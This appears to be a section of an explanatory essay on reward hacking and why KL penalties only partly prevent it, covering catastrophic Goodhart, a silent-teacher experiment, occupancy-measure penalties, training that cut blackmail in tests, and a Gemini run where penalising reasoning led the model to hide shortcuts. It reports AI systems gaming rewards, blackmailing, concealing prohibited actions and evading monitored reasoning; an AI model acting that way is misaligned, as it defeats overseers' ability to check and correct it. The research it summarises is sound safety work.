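In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when a KL penalty can protect against a flawed reward. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the real value of a reply and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme errors still occur occasionally.

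With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can behave like the pretrained model nearly all the time and very occasionally produce a reply with an extremely high score. Suppose the policy produces replies that score above t with probability 10/t. Those replies alone contribute at least 10 to its average reward. The table gives the policy's approximate KL divergence from the pretrained model for two made-up reward distributions. A reply from the pretrained model scores above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed one.

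| Score of the extreme replies | How often the policy gives them | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same reward with almost no KL divergence by making its exploits rarer and more extreme, whereas with the light tail it still needs near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general. If the extreme scores come from error, then as the KL divergence approaches zero, the measured reward can grow without limit while the real value stays no higher than the pretrained model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

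They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the real value without limit if the error and the real value are independent and both light-tailed, and the real value has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on length, which also affects how useful an answer is.

Capping the reward for each reply prevents the catastrophic case. The speed rewards in the locomotion work mostly have such a cap, since exp(−error) can't exceed 1. But a cap does not prevent ordinary exploits. The robot that vibrated its legs learned to do so for a gain of less than 0.1 per step over the natural gait. The cap must also apply to each reply, because if designers squash only the average reward into a fixed range, a policy can get close to the maximum with a few extreme replies and then gain little by departing from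 the pretrained model in the rest.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models built on language models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary generated text looked light-tailed. For random strings of tokens (word fragments), the pattern was less clear in the larger model. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

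This is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't cover rewards from other sources, such as points for passing software tests, where one exploit might pass all of them. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason why training on human feedback has worked, since heavy-tailed errors are common elsewhere and nothing rules them out here.

### Simple actions that no person would take

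The theorem about heavy tails takes the pretrained model as given. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how well such a model represents the people it imitates. A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitation of a person and still have a large divergence from the person. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because its data can't rule it out. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person.

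A careful imitator has to leave room for such actions in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well so far.
2. Write a second program that copies the first until some event that has never happened, and from then on maximises the reward.
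3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, n, which covers the description of the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Its weight is therefore about 2⁻ⁿ times that of the first.
4. No data can change this ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions up to now.
5. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, so a policy can switch to it for at most about 0.69n nats.

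With 20 extra bits, the switch adds about 14 nats of KL divergence in total over the rest of the agent's life, however long it lasts and however decent the imitated people were. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extraordinarily slowly, and compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

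No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher talking with a student. The base version of the language model Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the prior. A separate classifier scored how positive the student's replies were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Cohen and colleagues capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the prior over the conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

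With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher used most of this budget in the first few turns. After that, the base model predicted more silence because the conversation was already mostly silent, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time.

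A budget of 10 nats lets the agent adopt behaviour that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model that imitates them. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the teacher with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time.

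The experiment confirms that a policy can exploit simple behaviour with little KL divergence. It doesn't confirm the theory's claim that the highest-reward behaviour is simple because it is optimal, since silence earned a high reward here through a quirk in the classifier. With the same limit on total KL divergence, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty messages, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

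A simpler distance can be a worse penalty than KL divergence. Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved, so shifting 1% of it adds the same penalty whether the new action was common or impossible under the pretrained model. KL divergence at least makes the penalty infinite when the new policy gives any probability to an impossible action.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any explanation of the person that remains plausible. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. With high probability, a policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the real person. But nobody knows how to compute the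 imitator for a realistic model, and an agent held this close to human behaviour may be less able to outperform people.

### Comparing where a policy goes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a reward because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a good stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But when the simulator's self-driving cars were trained on average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, which let cars on the highway speed up while those on the ramps never reached their destinations.

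A proxy reward, in their definition, has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as a model of human driving. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. Let P be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and T the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The bound is

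T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, the average over what the new policy does of (its frequency / the base policy's frequency) − 1.

To derive the bound, we first scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has the same scale and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the error's average by at most √χ². So P is at most rT + √((1 − r²)χ²), which rearranges to the bound.

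Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 1. If χ² is 9, the guaranteed gain is 0.25. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The proxy can rise by at most √χ², so with r at 0.8 a policy must achieve more than 60% of the largest possible proxy gain for its χ² to guarantee that the true reward has improved.

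Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare exploits much more heavily than KL divergence does. For a reply 1,000 times more likely under the new policy than under the base policy, the ratio counts as 1,000 in χ² but only as its logarithm, 6.9, in the KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy that gives extreme replies 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its χ² is about 100,000. This protection requires the proxy to have finite variance, which some heavy-tailed rewards lack.

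A penalty that compares the states a policy reaches with the base policy's can detect drift that a penalty comparing actions misses. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated insulin controller on a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The controller gave slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions always looked close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

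The table gives the true reward in five tests, as the median of five runs. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

| Test | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
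| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Policies trained without a penalty did far worse than the base policy in every test. In the insulin test, most of the benefit came from comparing states, since a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. In the tomato test, where a robot could stand in a sprinkler and see every plant as watered, using chi-squared divergence made the larger difference. In the pandemic test, a KL penalty on states alone scored best, at −10.24, so the penalty favoured by the theory doesn't always give the best result.

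The chatbot row is weaker evidence. A chatbot that gives one reply takes only one action, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, and only the switch from KL to chi-squared could help. The gain of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs of the KL version. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at its best penalty strength, judged by the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. Their formula for the strength also depends on the true reward, through r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and looks for policies that still perform well when the true reward is uncertain.

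Like AMP, this method trains a discriminator alongside the policy, because occupancy measures have no simple formula. But the two methods treat unfamiliar behaviour very differently.

| Method | What it compares | Cost of something 1,000 times likelier under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| AMP | pairs of successive body states | loses 0.75 of style reward, compared with an exact match |
| KL penalty on actions | probability of each action in each state | 6.9 × β |
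| Laidlaw and colleagues | states, usually with actions | 1,000 × λ/√χ² |

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. AMP caps the loss, so a large enough task reward can always outweigh it. AMP also leaves out the surroundings. An insulin controller judged that way, without the patient's glucose, would pass. Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy acts in the same environment as the new policy, so the comparison can include everything that happens there.

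As Laidlaw and colleagues predicted, the difference between comparing actions and comparing states starts to matter for language models too as they take on tasks with many steps. The state in these tasks includes files, accounts and other people's messages, and their usual distribution is much harder to specify than that of glucose levels.

### Starting from the prior without paying for it

Some developers might drop the KL penalty and rely only on starting from the pretrained model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit penalty changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance from its starting point. Training with the penalty gave a higher measured reward at the same distance, but not a higher true reward. The usual training algorithm also limits how far the policy moves in each update, which acts as a mild KL penalty.

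These results apply to training that stops early. A starting point loses its influence as training continues. In *HuMBLE*, the humanoid's natural gait turned into a wobble once no robot earned reward for matching recordings. A fixed penalty doesn't reliably preserve that influence either. When Cohen and colleagues tried one, a weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, while a strong one kept the agent from learning anything. Yu and colleagues had the same trouble with torque penalties for walking characters. Cohen and colleagues switched to a fixed total budget, which is easier to control, but their silent teacher example shows that even a modest budget can allow bad behaviour.

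### Changing the prior itself

If a pretrained model has learned bad conduct, developers can change what it learned instead of preserving it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying this at Anthropic after the blackmail tests. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though users, rather than the model, faced the dilemmas in the training examples. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

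Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The summary in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses cut blackmail from 22% to 15%, and that training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3%. It also reports that about 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas had as much effect as 85 million tokens of cases that imitated the test.

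In the formula for the best policy, this kind of training changes π₀, not the reward. Going from 22% to 3% cuts the odds of blackmail about ninefold. Lowering the reward for blackmail by 2.2β would have the same effect, but only in situations where somebody thought to apply the penalty. Reasons cover more situations than examples do, for the same reason that Xu and colleagues' models planned better after putting a household preference into words.

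According to ice-ice-bear, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored 0% on the original blackmail test. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that a model can improve on a test without improving elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide prohibited actions.

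The two reports are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on reasons and stories carried over further than training on examples that imitated the test. Lindsey judged that, as of December 2026, such training often did not carry over far enough. A walking robot has the same problem with commands that no motion-capture performer carried out, but a stumble is easier to notice than a change in a model's conduct.

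### When the score reaches only the words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

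| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model wrote much less about shortcuts while apparently taking more of them. If the features in the second row track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in wording therefore greatly overstates the decline in shortcuts the model openly discussed.

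In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in other runs.

AMP similarly does not account for hard landings. In Google's run, the penalty applied to what the model wrote about a shortcut, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty was to write less.

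A KL penalty would have done little to stop this, because it strongly discourages only behaviour that was rare before training. The model already left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start. Raising that share to 36.4% requires a divergence of only about 0.22 nats per shortcut, and raising it to 100% would require about 2.2.
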